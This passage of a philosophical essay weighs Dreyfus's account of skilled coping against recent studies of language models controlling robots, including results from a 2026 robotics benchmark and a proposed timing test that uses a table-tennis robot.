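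The models also did badly at some jobs that people do without much thought. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Chapman, following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, held that most of life is like making breakfast and very unlike chess. These results partly support this view, though fitting a part onto a moving cart isn't much like chess either.

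*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of connecting language models to robots. The models mostly failed when they had to choose movements directly. On kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, none succeeded more than 5.5% of the time, and none could make a humanoid stand up from the floor. A walking robot needs about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while waiting for each command. The models did much better when they gave instructions to a trained policy that handled the movements.

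Dreyfus would have expected the language model's plans to depend on a separate system to keep the robot upright, as they did here. He wrote that "I can only deliberate on the background of continued coping". As he would also have predicted, a policy for a robot arm usually did worse when a language model supervised it, much as watching oneself hammer can spoil the hammering. But the best recent supervisors nearly matched the policy alone, and they helped with tasks that it could not do by itself. Much of the earlier loss was therefore probably due to poor supervision rather than to supervision itself.

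Whether a robot that plans in this way could count as a skilled coper depends on how strictly we separate skill from thought. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, distinguishes a strong view, on which experts use no rules in their area of skill, from a weak view, on which they use both rules and implicit knowledge, depending on the situation. He thinks Dreyfus held the strong view. On the weak view, deliberation would not disqualify a robot that combines a fluent policy with a language model that takes over when something unusual happens. Even then, the robot's success in an unfamiliar room would not show that the policy was coping, because the language model might have done all the adjusting.

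A tester could check whether a robot's recovery depends on deliberation by taking away the time to think. If the robot recovers from a slipping cup only when the simulation pauses, it does. When a ball clips the net, Ace has only a fraction of a second to change its stroke. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested needed more than two seconds for each command, so none of them could have worked out the answer in time. Ace's robustness is therefore better evidence of coping than equal success by a robot that stops to reason. Speed alone can't establish that Ace is coping, though, because a conventional motor controller also corrects errors quickly.
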